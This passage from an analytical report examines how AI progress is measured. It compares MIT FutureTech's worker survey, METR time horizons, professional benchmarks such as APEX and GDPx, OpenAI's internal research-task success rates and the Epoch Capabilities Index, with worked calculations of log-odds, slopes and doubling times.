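To measure the pace, Mertens and colleagues selected the leading models available in each quarter, from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in the second quarter of 2024 to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the third quarter of 2025. They fitted this equation to 31,596 ratings:

log-odds of acceptance = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀(m) + 0.411 × y,

where m is the number of minutes a person needs for the task and y is the number of years from January 2023 to the model's release. Each additional year multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 1.5, whatever the length of the task. The equation gives these success rates:

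| Human time | Second quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 | Start of 2030, if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 69% | 79% | 96% |
| 1.5 hours | 60% | 71% | 94% |
| 24 hours | 51% | 63% | 91% |

The failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on task length. In METR's terms, the length of task AI could do at a fixed success rate was doubling every 2.7 months.

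The two figures give very different impressions of the same progress. When the curve is nearly flat, a small rise in success carries it a long way to the right, so the time horizon lengthens enormously although AI completes only slightly more of the work. The doubling time in months is

12 × 0.301 × slope ÷ yearly gain in log-odds,

where 0.301 is the logarithm of 2 to base 10. With a slope of 0.308 and a gain of 0.411, the result is 2.7 months. With a slope of 1.08 and exactly the same yearly gain, it would be 9.5 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by changes in the success rate.

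The 50% time horizon is just as fragile here, because the curve is so flat that a modest change in the estimated success rate can move the horizon tenfold. One of their calculations puts it at about three hours for the leading models of mid-2024, but the equation above puts it at about 30 hours.

Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 leading models will give minimally sufficient answers 88% to 97% of the time, depending on task length. The projected range is 85% to 96% for answers that meet the average worker's standard and 78% to 91% for answers better than an average worker's. The projection assumes that the log-odds of success keep rising at the same yearly rate and that the slope stays the same. It also relies on the shape of the curve at high success rates, where the survey has little data, since most observed rates lie between 40% and 70%. The researchers got similar results with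 another common curve.

They call the projection an upper bound because they expect limits on computing power, and perhaps slower gains in hardware and algorithms, to hold AI back. If progress speeds up, as it has in software, the projection is no longer an upper bound. Noisy ratings could instead lower the scores. If workers rejected one good answer in ten through carelessness or personal taste, even a perfect AI would score only 90%.

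The newest models in the survey date from August 2025. The equation predicts a success rate of about 80% on 90-minute tasks for models released in late 2026, which new ratings could test. But a 700-word written answer would show little about whether a newer model had become better at using tools, correcting its mistakes or managing a long piece of work.

### Can 700 words stand for a week's work?

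In one task, which workers judged would take a week, a training specialist must design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees. The programme has a budget of $150,000 and must suit a unionised workforce on two sites and three shifts. A specialist doing this at work would probably spend much of the week consulting managers, checking costs and revising drafts. The AI had to describe its design in no more than 700 words.

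The format changes shorter tasks too. In a 30-minute example, a teacher helps a student with dyslexia revise an essay over a video call, but the AI only has to outline what the teacher would do. A four-hour example calls for a presentation of 10 to 12 slides, but the AI can return only text.

If the survey shrinks long tasks more than short ones but still records the time a human would need for the full task, AI will look too strong on long tasks and the curve will look too flat. This would be a serious problem for the rising-tide result, which rests mainly on the curve's flatness.

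Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the survey leaves out tasks that require files, software or repeated conversations with other people, but they note that workers confirmed each example was realistic and representative. That helps, but a worker can recognise a request as realistic without believing that 700 words would complete the job.

### Could poor time estimates have flattened the curve?

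Workers estimated how long each task would take, usually after reading the AI answers, and nobody timed people doing the tasks. Errors in these estimates flatten the curve because they place some short tasks among the long ones and vice versa.

Mertens and colleagues calculated how large the errors in the workers' times would have to be to explain the whole difference from METR's curve. They started with METR's slope of 1.08, treated the workers' times as correct, and added random errors to them until the slope fell to 0.27. The median error had to be 5.5-fold, which would turn a two-hour task into one of 22 minutes or 11 hours. They consider errors that large implausible.

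The workers' times already contain errors, however, so a fairer test is how much of their existing spread is error. As an approximation,

measured slope = true slope × (variance of true log times ÷ variance of reported log times).

At the earlier stage of the survey, 80% of the reported times were between 25 minutes and 30 hours. With that spread, errors would have to account for three quarters of the variance to reduce a slope of 1.08 to 0.27. The median error would then be about 2.6-fold, which is large but much more plausible than 5.5-fold.

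METR's error range for its experts' time estimates implies a median error of about a factor of two. If the workers in FutureTech's survey estimated times equally accurately, the survey's true slope would be about 0.47. Timing errors may therefore make the effect of task length look considerably smaller than it is, but correcting them probably wouldn't make the survey's curve as steep as METR's.

Mistaken ratings would flatten it further. Mertens and colleagues doubt that noise in the ratings biases their results much, but random mistakes pull success rates towards 50%, as they do in GDPval. If 15% of ratings were wrong, true success rates of 95% and 40% would appear as 82% and 43%. Only one worker rated each answer, so the survey can't directly measure how often ratings are wrong.

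The researchers tested two other explanations. METR's suite includes tasks that take only seconds, which AI almost always passes, but leaving out the shortest tasks lowered METR's slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. Combining many models could have made a steep curve look flatter, but the curves for individual models were not systematically steeper. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more. METR's tasks mostly have a definite right answer, whereas a staff rota or a lesson plan can be acceptable in many forms.

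### From an acceptable answer to an automated task

Mertens and colleagues warn that a 60% success rate does not mean firms could automate 60% of tasks. Their sample overrepresents occupations that are easy to survey, which may also be easier to automate. The median wage in the sampled occupations is $29 an hour, compared with $33 in the full set they plan to cover. The prompts also contained all the information the AI needed, but an employer might find that information expensive to collect or be legally barred from sharing it.

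Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, argues that firms will give work to AI when it is cheaper than a person, regardless of what it can do in a demonstration. As in GDPval, that cost includes the time people spend checking the AI's work. Mertens told Murray that many jobs include tasks language models cannot do, and expects firms to divide the work between people and AI rather than eliminate whole occupations.

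## Checking scores against complete assignments and work inside companies

A professional assignment usually involves a folder of files, several programs and incomplete instructions, unlike the short requests in FutureTech's survey. If AI does much worse under those conditions, its scores on simpler tasks overstate how close it is to doing a professional's job. Several companies now test agents on long assignments, and some AI developers publish how often agents complete tasks assigned by the developers' own researchers.

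### Law and finance on two tests

Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and grade tasks for AI developers, publishes a set of leaderboards called *APEX Benchmarks*. One of the tests, APEX-Agents, has assignments in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Each would take a professional several hours, and the agent has to move between Google's office programs to complete it. In autumn 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored highest, at 75.5% with a margin of error of 4.7 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5%.

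SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, released a much harder test, *GDPx*, in November. It has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, biology, law, finance and AI research. Opus 5.5 scored highest at 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. In the article that introduced the test, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report that almost every model scored zero in law and finance.

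The results for Opus 5.5 are hard to reconcile:

| Test | Field | Score of Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Banking, corporate law and consulting | 73.5% |
| APEX-SWE | Software engineering | 67.6% |
| APEX-Accounting | Accounting | 61.8% |
| GDPx | All 11 domains | 12.0% |
| GDPx | Law; finance | Zero or close to it |

On Mercor's tests, Opus 5.5 looks at least as good at banking, law and consulting as at software engineering, but on GDPx it does worst at law and finance. The model is the same, so the difference must come from the tasks and from how each company scores them.

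### Choosing tasks that AI fails

Kan and colleagues wanted a test that the best models had not mastered. They describe how much expertise it takes to write finance or cybersecurity tasks that these models solve less than 20% of the time and that are hard for the right reasons. If designers keep only such tasks, models will score low because of how the tasks were chosen, and the score is weak evidence of how well AI performs across the field. Suppose a law firm has 1,000 tasks, and an AI always succeeds on 700 of them and always fails on the other 300. A random sample of these tasks would give a score of about 70%, while a test made up only of the tasks the AI fails would give 0%.

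Keeping only the tasks that an existing model fails also distorts comparisons over time. Suppose two equally capable models each solve half of a large set of tasks, and the tasks one solves are unrelated to the tasks the other solves. If the designers keep only the tasks the first model failed, the first model scores 0% and the second 50%. New models may therefore seem to improve quickly at first, partly because the designers didn't use those models' failures to choose the tasks.

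The fields in GDPx, like its tasks, are not representative. Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where very capable models pay for themselves, so they think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET's list of occupations. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. Choosing fields this way is sensible for comparing the leading models, but it makes the 12% useless as an estimate of how much professional work AI can do.

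Some low scores are unrelated to ability. Anthropic and OpenAI use safety classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests, and these sometimes stop Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra from working on tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research into making AI behave as intended). Kan and colleagues call Meta's Muse Wonder Full the best available model for cybersecurity by a meaningful margin. A security firm choosing a model needs to know that, but someone who wants to know which fields AI has mastered could easily mistake a blocked request for a lack of skill.

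Mercor has also written new tasks for existing public tests, which gives a more direct view of how much the choice of tasks matters. BrowseComp asks agents to find obscure information on the web. Mercor lists these scores for the public test and its own extended version:

| Model | Public BrowseComp | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 89.4% | 63.2% |
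| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.8% | 48.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.3% | 47.2% |

The five models' scores span six points on the public test and 26 on the extended one, and the models rank in a different order. The spread is narrower on the public test partly because scores bunch together near 100%, but the gap between the best and worst models still roughly doubles in log-odds, from 0.5 to 1.1. Developers may have trained their models on material resembling the public questions, and some models may have benefited more than others.

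### No professionals on the leaderboard

Neither Mercor nor SemiAnalysis lists a score for human professionals beside the models' scores, so their tests, like FutureTech's survey, cannot show how close AI is to expert performance. The best score on GDPx is especially hard to interpret because specialists might fail most of its tasks or complete nearly all of them. In Microsoft's study, physicians with reference books diagnosed only 36% of the very hard cases, so experts can fail most of a test they consider difficult.

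Some of the companies behind these tests gain from results that leave room for improvement. Mercor's business depends on AI developers wanting more expert-written material. SemiAnalysis built GDPx with 14 specialist data companies, and firms of that kind sell developers practice tasks for training models, so a score of zero in finance helps them sell finance tasks. SemiAnalysis also sells subscriptions to its research, and a new ranking attracts readers. OpenAI had the opposite interest when it built GDPval, since good results would help it sell AI to employers, although a competitor's model came first. These interests probably influence which tasks a company chooses to include, but they don't make any of the scores wrong.

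Test builders also favour certain fields. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, cite an estimate that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to topics such as mathematics and coding, although the related occupations account for 3.5% of US jobs. To fill the gaps, they had language models write test questions for all 2,087 work activities in O*NET. By their account, these questions cost under $1,000, while GDPval's cost more than $500,000. Their tests predict GDPval's results by occupation better than general tests of AI ability do.

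Wan and colleagues concede that GDPval's tasks are of higher quality than those in the cheaper tests, because they require tools, web searches and finished deliverables. In the cheaper tests, a language model judges whether each answer is better or worse than one from o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. The scores therefore only rank AI systems against each other, as Elo ratings do, though they can cover nearly any occupation.

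Wan and colleagues also simulated workers who use a chatbot to save time. Apart from chatbots' inherent limits, such as being unable to do physical work, the main obstacles were privacy rules and proprietary systems. AI developers can largely remove these obstacles for their own staff by having agents work directly with the company's code and computers.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers real tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimated success rates for agents working without human help. The log-odds in the last column are calculated from those rates.

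| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.28 |

The average hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If both kinds of task take people about equally long, this difference of 2.4 in log-odds corresponds to a 16-fold difference in time horizon, using METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. Both kinds of task come from the same research organisation, and most studies would count both as software work.

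An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), explains how OpenAI measures success. It sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would need, used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November figures use the same method, including the omitted tasks could change the success rates substantially. For example, if the outcome was uncertain for a third of the two-to-four-hour tasks, the success rate for all of them could be anywhere from 31% to 64%.

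Requiring agents to work without help also lowers their success rate substantially. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. If that was still true in October, agents with occasional help succeeded on more than 70% of such tasks, twice the unaided rate. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes human direction, so a system could meet it and still have a low rate of unaided success on much shorter tasks.

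Agents can be valuable to researchers despite failing often, because a failed attempt takes little human time if the researcher notices quickly. The Rundown AI reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Some OpenAI teams hold office hours to help researchers with technical problems. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The fall in attendance is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on an AI classifier's rating of the work.

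Researchers mostly plan the work themselves and have agents carry it out. According to the September report, high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's staff criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The success rates therefore describe how well agents do the tasks that researchers choose to give them, which are only part of a researcher's job.

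Anthropic says its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, The Rundown AI reports. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure, and Anthropic weighted tasks by how long people would spend on them. The figure is a share of all the work rather than a success rate, so it can rise because staff delegate more, even if Claude succeeds no more often.

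Outsiders can check little of this. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers progress faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. OpenAI's figures are more useful to the public because they include both successes and failures, broken down by task length.

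### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

OpenAI's researchers saw their agents fail more than half of the tasks that take a person three hours, although an AI with a time horizon of about a working week on software tests should rarely fail tasks of that length. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that forecasts based on METR's time horizons greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work.

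Naam compares time horizons at 80% success instead of 50%. For the benchmark side, he uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number, and converts that number into a METR time horizon. When he matches models, the converted horizon is 33 times as long as the one implied by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one implied by Google's data. Google's data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards.

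A second comparison produces even larger gaps. Naam estimates that the best AI of 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The success rates in the table above roughly confirm the figure for OpenAI. If we take three hours and six hours as the typical lengths of tasks in the two groups, a straight line through the October log-odds gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes. The 80% horizon is much less certain than the 50% horizon because the line has to extend well below two hours to reach it.

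The estimate of 26.7 hours is more doubtful. With METR's average slope, a model with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would have a 50% horizon of about 130 hours. But GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon is about 40 hours, which implies an 80% horizon of about eight hours. Much of the size of the ratios of 133 and 177 therefore comes from the conversion from the index. Naam's smaller ratios are more credible, and the 50% horizons differ by a similar order of magnitude, since 40 hours is almost 20 times the roughly two hours from OpenAI's data.

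Part of Naam's 33-fold gap comes from differences in who set the task lengths. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's tasks come from researchers who know the company's code. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a person with that knowledge, and newcomers would need four times as long, the gap shrinks to about eightfold. Timing newcomers on tasks from OpenAI's researchers would settle this, but nobody has published that comparison.

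Some delegated tasks may also be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in another team's system, or to make an unworkable idea work. METR's staff remove impossible tasks from a test when they find them, but such tasks remain in a company's records as failures. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With METR's average slope, this alone makes the 80% horizon less than half as long, while the 50% horizon falls by only about a quarter. Naam's choice of 80% makes the result especially sensitive to impossible tasks. OpenAI has not reported how often its researchers succeed on the same tasks, so the human success rate is unknown here too.

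How researchers choose what to delegate could bias the results in either direction. They presumably give agents work they expect them to manage, in which case the horizon across all their work is shorter than the measured one. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. The Rundown AI notes that researchers may instead have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would explain part of the rise since March.

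These explanations could account for most of the gap, though the sizes of the corrections are guesses. Even if they account for all of it, Naam is right to warn that an employer who reads that AI has a time horizon of 40 hours and delegates a week's work without supervision is likely to be disappointed. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on those in METR's original suite.

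Naam also argues that AI is improving much more slowly in real work than forecasts predict. OpenAI's data support this only at high reliability. Between March and October, the log-odds of success rose by 1.05 for the shorter tasks and 1.28 for the longer ones. With METR's average slope, this implies that the time horizon doubled every 3.3 to 4 months, close to the 3.6 months METR measured on its own tasks.

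Fitting a separate slope to each month's data changes the answer. The 50% horizon then grows from about 55 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling roughly every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. Success improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and widened the gap between the two horizons. By this measure, agents have improved much more for people who accept success half the time than for people who need dependable results. Both calculations rest on two success rates per month and a changing mix of tasks, so they can't show that performance on real work is improving exactly as fast as performance on benchmarks, but they are evidence against the claim that benchmark progress has hardly reached real work.

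### When people judge the whole result

Automatic scoring may explain part of the gap between test results and real work, since agents do substantially worse when METR judges the whole result. Automatic checks of new software may not detect missing documentation, code that other engineers can't follow, or a change that breaks something untested.

Suppose automatic tests pass half of an agent's eight-hour tasks, and reviewers find that half of the passing results still need substantial work. If those results count as failures, the success rate falls from 50% to 25%. With METR's average slope, the agent's 50% horizon then shrinks from eight hours to a little over two. A modestly stricter standard can therefore greatly shorten the measured horizon for the same agent and tasks.

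Like a win-or-tie rate, a pass rate treats near misses and complete failures alike. If an agent writes software that would take a person eight hours, but the code needs 20 minutes of tidying, a strict reviewer fails it even though the agent has saved most of a day. A pass rate is therefore a better measure of whether an agent can work alone than of how much time it saves.

Some work has no automatic test. For their November update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR included tasks that call for judgement and matter to AI research. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

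Designing an evaluation resembles the work that OpenAI's researchers mostly keep for themselves. The designer has to decide what is worth measuring, foresee how a model might score well without having the ability being tested, and judge whether the result would change anyone's mind. A design can follow every written instruction and still be useless. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts during training, has produced much of the progress in mathematics and coding because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

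Models have nevertheless improved at this kind of work. A year earlier, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, but a design may be competent enough to clear METR's bar without being one its researchers would want to run. They have seen many evaluations and have particular needs, so many designs by human specialists might disappoint them too. The press summary gives no rate for human designs, so the philosophical task is the better comparison with people, although it is further from most paid work.

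Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" cannot be measured in log-odds or hours, so it cannot show whether AI's judgement is improving as fast as its software skills.

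## Testing whether domains improve at similar rates

In METR's nine-benchmark study, time horizons in most fields doubled every two to six months. Fields with the same doubling time can still progress at different rates, because a doubling reflects a smaller gain in success rate in fields where success falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

### One unit for every slope

METR assumed that the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time tasks double in length. Mertens and colleagues, in MIT FutureTech's survey of workers, report a fall of 0.27 for each tenfold increase. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so

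slope per tenfold increase = 3.32 × slope per doubling.

METR's slope is therefore about 2.0 per tenfold increase, and the survey's is about 0.08 per doubling. A second formula turns a doubling time into the gain in success on tasks of a fixed length:

yearly gain in log-odds = slope per doubling × 12 ÷ doubling time in months.

For software, a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of four months give a gain of 1.8 a year. For the survey, a slope of 0.08 and a doubling time of 2.7 months give 0.36 a year, but the better figure is 0.41, which Mertens and colleagues estimated directly for the leading models.

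Driving needs its own calculation because METR used a different curve for it. Tesla's horizon grew about 1.5-fold a year, which would raise the chance of completing a given trip without a disengagement from 50% to 63% in one year.

| Field | Doubling time | Gain in log-odds a year | Where a 50% success rate stands a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written job tasks, FutureTech's survey | 2.7 months | 0.41 | 60% |
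| Software, METR's suite | 4 months | 1.8 | 86% |
| Driving, Tesla's system | 20 months | 0.55 | 63% |

The survey's tasks show the fastest progress when measured by doubling time, and driving is far behind. When measured by success rate, however, software is far ahead and driving is slightly ahead of the survey's tasks.

The doubling time is the better measure for estimating how long a project AI can take on, while log-odds are better for estimating when AI will do an occupation's existing tasks as reliably as professionals do. Going from 70% to 95% success requires a gain of 2.1 in log-odds, which takes 14 months at the software rate and about five years at the survey's rate.

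The two measures can even move in opposite directions within one study. When Mertens and colleagues replaced the lenient standard with one that counted only answers better than an average worker's, the doubling time fell from 2.7 months to 1.6, but the time for the failure rate to halve rose from 2.2 to 2.8 years to 3.2 to 4.5 years.

Doubling times are no better for comparing job families. In personal care, the log-odds of an acceptable answer fell by 0.39 for each tenfold increase in task length, but among healthcare practitioners they fell by only 0.06. If both families gained 0.41 in log-odds a year, their doubling times would be 3.4 months and about 16 days. In legal work, longer tasks had slightly higher success rates, so the formula gives no meaningful doubling time. In about half of the families, the effect of length was indistinguishable from zero.

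Errors in the survey could explain part of its difference from software, but probably not most of it. Correcting for noisy time estimates might steepen its slope to about 0.47 per tenfold increase and lengthen its doubling time to 4.1 months, almost the same as for software. The yearly gain in log-odds would hardly change and would still be less than a quarter of the software figure. Mistaken ratings could affect the yearly gain more. If 15% of them were wrong, the true gain would be about 0.67 a year, still little more than a third of the gain in software.

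### Why one data set has two slopes

Mertens and colleagues put the slope for METR's software tasks at 1.08 per tenfold increase, not 2.0. Most of the difference probably comes from how they combined the AI models. METR fits a separate curve to each model, while Mertens and colleagues fit one curve to all the models together.

Suppose one model has a time horizon of one minute and another has a horizon of 100 minutes, and each has a slope of 2.0 per tenfold increase. These are their success rates:

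| Task length | Weaker model | Stronger model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| 100 minutes | 2% | 50% | 26% |

The average falls from 74% to 26% over two tenfold increases in task length, a slope of only 1.05. Each model's own curve is steeper, but the average declines gradually because the weaker model starts failing at much shorter lengths than the stronger one. METR's models range from very early systems to recent ones, so their horizons differ at least as widely as in this example.

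Pooling flattens the survey's curve much less, because its models had more similar success rates. A like-for-like comparison is therefore 2.0 for METR's software tasks against about 0.3 for the survey. Length matters six or seven times as much in METR's tasks, which is more than the fourfold difference Mertens and colleagues report. Errors in the workers' time estimates would also have to be larger than they calculated to explain the whole gap.

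### What an assumed slope does to growth

The slope that METR assumed for benchmarks with only an overall score also affects how fast the horizon seems to grow. Suppose every task in a computer-use test takes a person 112 seconds, and the best AI score rises from 40% to 75%:

| | Slope of 0.6 per doubling | Slope of 0.3 per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at a score of 40% | 70 seconds | 44 seconds |
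| Horizon at a score of 75% | 6.6 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Growth in the horizon | 5.7-fold | 32-fold |

The scores are the same in both columns. If the rise took a year, the doubling time would be 4.8 months with the steeper slope and 2.4 months with the shallower one. Halving the assumed slope always halves the doubling time. The gain in log-odds is 1.5 in both cases because its calculation doesn't use the slope.

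METR found this problem in real data. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, the true slope is much steeper than 0.6. When METR ignored the detailed results and assumed a slope of 0.6, it converted o4-mini's high score into a much longer horizon than the detailed results supported, which made growth look too fast. On GPQA Diamond, length stopped predicting difficulty as models improved, so no single assumed slope would have suited both old and new models.

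The finding that computer use improves about as fast as software depends on such an assumption. The first item on METR's list of follow-up experiments includes getting results for individual tasks on OSWorld and WebArena, the two computer-use tests, because these could change the estimated growth rate. The agents' poor results on short tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* suggest that the true slope is shallower, which would mean the computer-use horizon grew faster than METR estimated. METR had more detailed results for mathematics contests, science questions and programming puzzles, so the evidence for doubling times of a few months is stronger there.

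### Tests in fields where AI improves

Even perfectly measured rates of improvement would describe only the fields that have tests, which tend to be those where people expect progress and can score the work easily. Easy scoring also makes it easier to train AI on that work, so it helps cause the progress that the tests measure.

Testing only the fields where AI improves quickly can make rates look more alike than they are. Suppose the true rates in different fields are spread evenly between 0 and 3 units of log-odds a year, but people build tests only in fields that gain at least 1.5. The measured rates would then differ by a factor of two at most, and the tests alone would not show that AI had stalled in some of the other fields.

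METR expects benchmarks to be easier for AI than real work in the same field, but does not know whether the gap is a constant factor or a difference in how fast AI improves. If real work is harder by a constant factor of eight in task length, and the horizon doubles every four months, AI always reaches a given length in real work one year after reaching it on the benchmark. If the two horizons start equal but the one for real work doubles every eight months, the gap is eightfold after two years and 64-fold after four.

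OpenAI's data on work delegated by its own researchers fit a constant factor, since success on those tasks improved by roughly 2 units of log-odds a year, about the same rate as on benchmarks. But AI developers have strong reasons to train for that kind of work. FutureTech's tasks were chosen from a government list of occupations rather than for being easy to score, and success on them improved by only 0.41 units of log-odds a year. The comparison is imperfect because FutureTech's survey stopped at models from August 2025 and allowed no tools. It still gives some reason to suspect that the fields with the best tests improve faster than the rest.

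### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one underlying ability drove AI's performance in every field, missing tests would matter less, because progress in the measured fields would carry over to the others. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Naam used to estimate time horizons, rests on a model with a single ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

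score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))).

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. Two AI models that never took the same test can get comparable values of C, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

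The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old language test, to 0 and its steepness to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. Epoch AI later rescaled the index, and GPT-5 is now at about 150.

The equation is simple but fits the data well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation on average. Capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark. The leading models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, which corresponds to the time horizon doubling about every four months.

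A good fit does not show that fields improve at equal rates. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a steepness of 2, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 71%. On a second with the same difficulty but a steepness of 4, they would score 8% and 86%. The log-odds rise twice as much on the second benchmark, although the gain in capability is the same. Epoch AI notes that a benchmark with a steep curve is likely to saturate quickly. A fast rise in a field's scores may therefore mean that its test has tasks of very similar difficulty. The index can't separate this from faster progress in the field, because it gives each AI model only one value of C for all fields.

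A single capability index also hides differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. An employer choosing an AI model for one kind of work would learn more from these differences than from the index.

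The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit, even though the underlying results had not changed. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

### How many abilities lie behind the scores?

Researchers have tested the single-ability model with factor analysis and a related method, principal component analysis. Factor analysis looks for hidden variables that would explain why scores rise and fall together. The number of hidden variables researchers find depends partly on the statistical rule they use.

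Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one component accounted for about half of the variation in the scores behind the index. A second, much weaker component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models rank high on this second component if they are good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because five Claude models had the highest values. GPT-5 had the lowest.

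*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks and found that the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share. Both analyses used scores from Artificial Analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Older studies found different numbers of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one that analysed 29 models and separated comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Zhu mentions another that found eight factors, using a looser rule for how many to keep.

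Much of the dominant factor may reflect when models were released. Newer AI models tend to be better at everything, so scores from several years of releases will rise together even if the abilities are mostly unrelated. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between those from the same category, but it cautions that this effect raises correlations when benchmarks cover models from many years. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on the dominant factor. Removing the trend over time reduced that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for this drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the study can't show how much of the factor would remain among models released at the same time.

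Factor analysis also cannot test whether rates are equal. Suppose AI gains 1.8 units of log-odds a year in one field and 0.4 in another, both at constant rates. The correlation between the two fields is then 1, and a single factor explains all the variation, although one field improves four and a half times as fast. Zhu's method removes such differences before the analysis by rescaling every benchmark to the same average and spread. A dominant factor is therefore evidence that the tested fields improved together, but not that they improved at the same rate.

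Zhu also asked whether tests of paid work, including GDPval, measure something that academic tests miss. The tests of paid work did not form a separate factor. But when Zhu hid one of them and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks, using three factors worked slightly better than using a simple average, accounting for 81% of the variation instead of 77%. The advantage disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well. Those 11 benchmarks still included the other tests of paid work, so the result does not show how well academic tests alone would predict performance in an occupation.

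### Shared ability or parallel investment

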